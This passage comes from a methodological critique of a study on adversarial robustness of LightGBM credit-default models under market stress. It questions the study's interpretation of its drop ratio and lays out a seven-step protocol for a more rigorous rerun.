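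Baviskar's suggested explanation is that stress pushes risk scores closer to the cutoff, where a small change can flip a decision. The clean results weakly support this. If the cutoffs are probabilities, 14 stressed defaulters scored between 0.5 and 0.9, compared with 7 calm ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance or the smaller training set. Most scores were far from the cutoff. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0023 under stress, compared with about 0.25 for a model that gave everyone a probability near 0.5.

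Baviskar claims less in the paper's limitations than in its abstract. There, Baviskar calls the study a proof of concept on one dataset and claims that the effect exists and has a consistent direction, but not that its size is universal or that its cause has been identified. Baviskar also acknowledges that the VIX captures only one aspect of stress. However, Baviskar is mistaken in suggesting that 1.97 be read as a lower bound because only one kind of attack was used. A stronger attack would increase both drops, so the ratio could rise or fall. If the drops grew to 0.30 and 0.35, for example, the ratio would fall to 1.17.

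### What a rerun should report

The data are public and LightGBM trains quickly, so a much better test would cost little.

1. List every feature and remove those that did not exist when the borrower applied, judging each by its date rather than by how well it predicts. A clean AUROC far above 0.70 would be a sign that something has slipped through.
2. Train the calm model on a random 80,800 of its loans, then test both models on both sets of loans and report all four drops.
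3. Express the attack's limit in the same units in both conditions, and require the altered loans to be possible ones. Report results for several limits.
4. Use an attack designed for trees. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, search directly over combinations of leaves, the end points that an input reaches in each tree, and change one leaf at a time. Their method starts from an input that is already misclassified and looks for the closest one, so it would need adapting to a fixed limit. A random search is a useful second attack. If finite differences remain in the comparison, report how often the estimated gradient was exactly zero in each condition.
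5. Test on all the loans held out from training, about 33,200 calm and 20,200 stressed. At the published AUROCs, this would reduce the standard error of the difference from 0.0130 to about 0.0038.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with at least ten new splits of the loans and publish the drops from each. If the retraining standard deviation were 0.0125, ten splits would determine the difference to within about 0.012 either way. That is slightly optimistic, because the splits share many of their loans.
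7. Report the difference in drops and the ratio with their intervals, along with accuracy and the number of defaults missed at a cutoff fixed in advance. The clean AUROC will no longer be 1, so it will have an error of its own, correlated with that of the attacked AUROC because both come from the same loans. Resampling whole loans takes care of this, while applying Hanley and McNeil's formula to each score separately does not.
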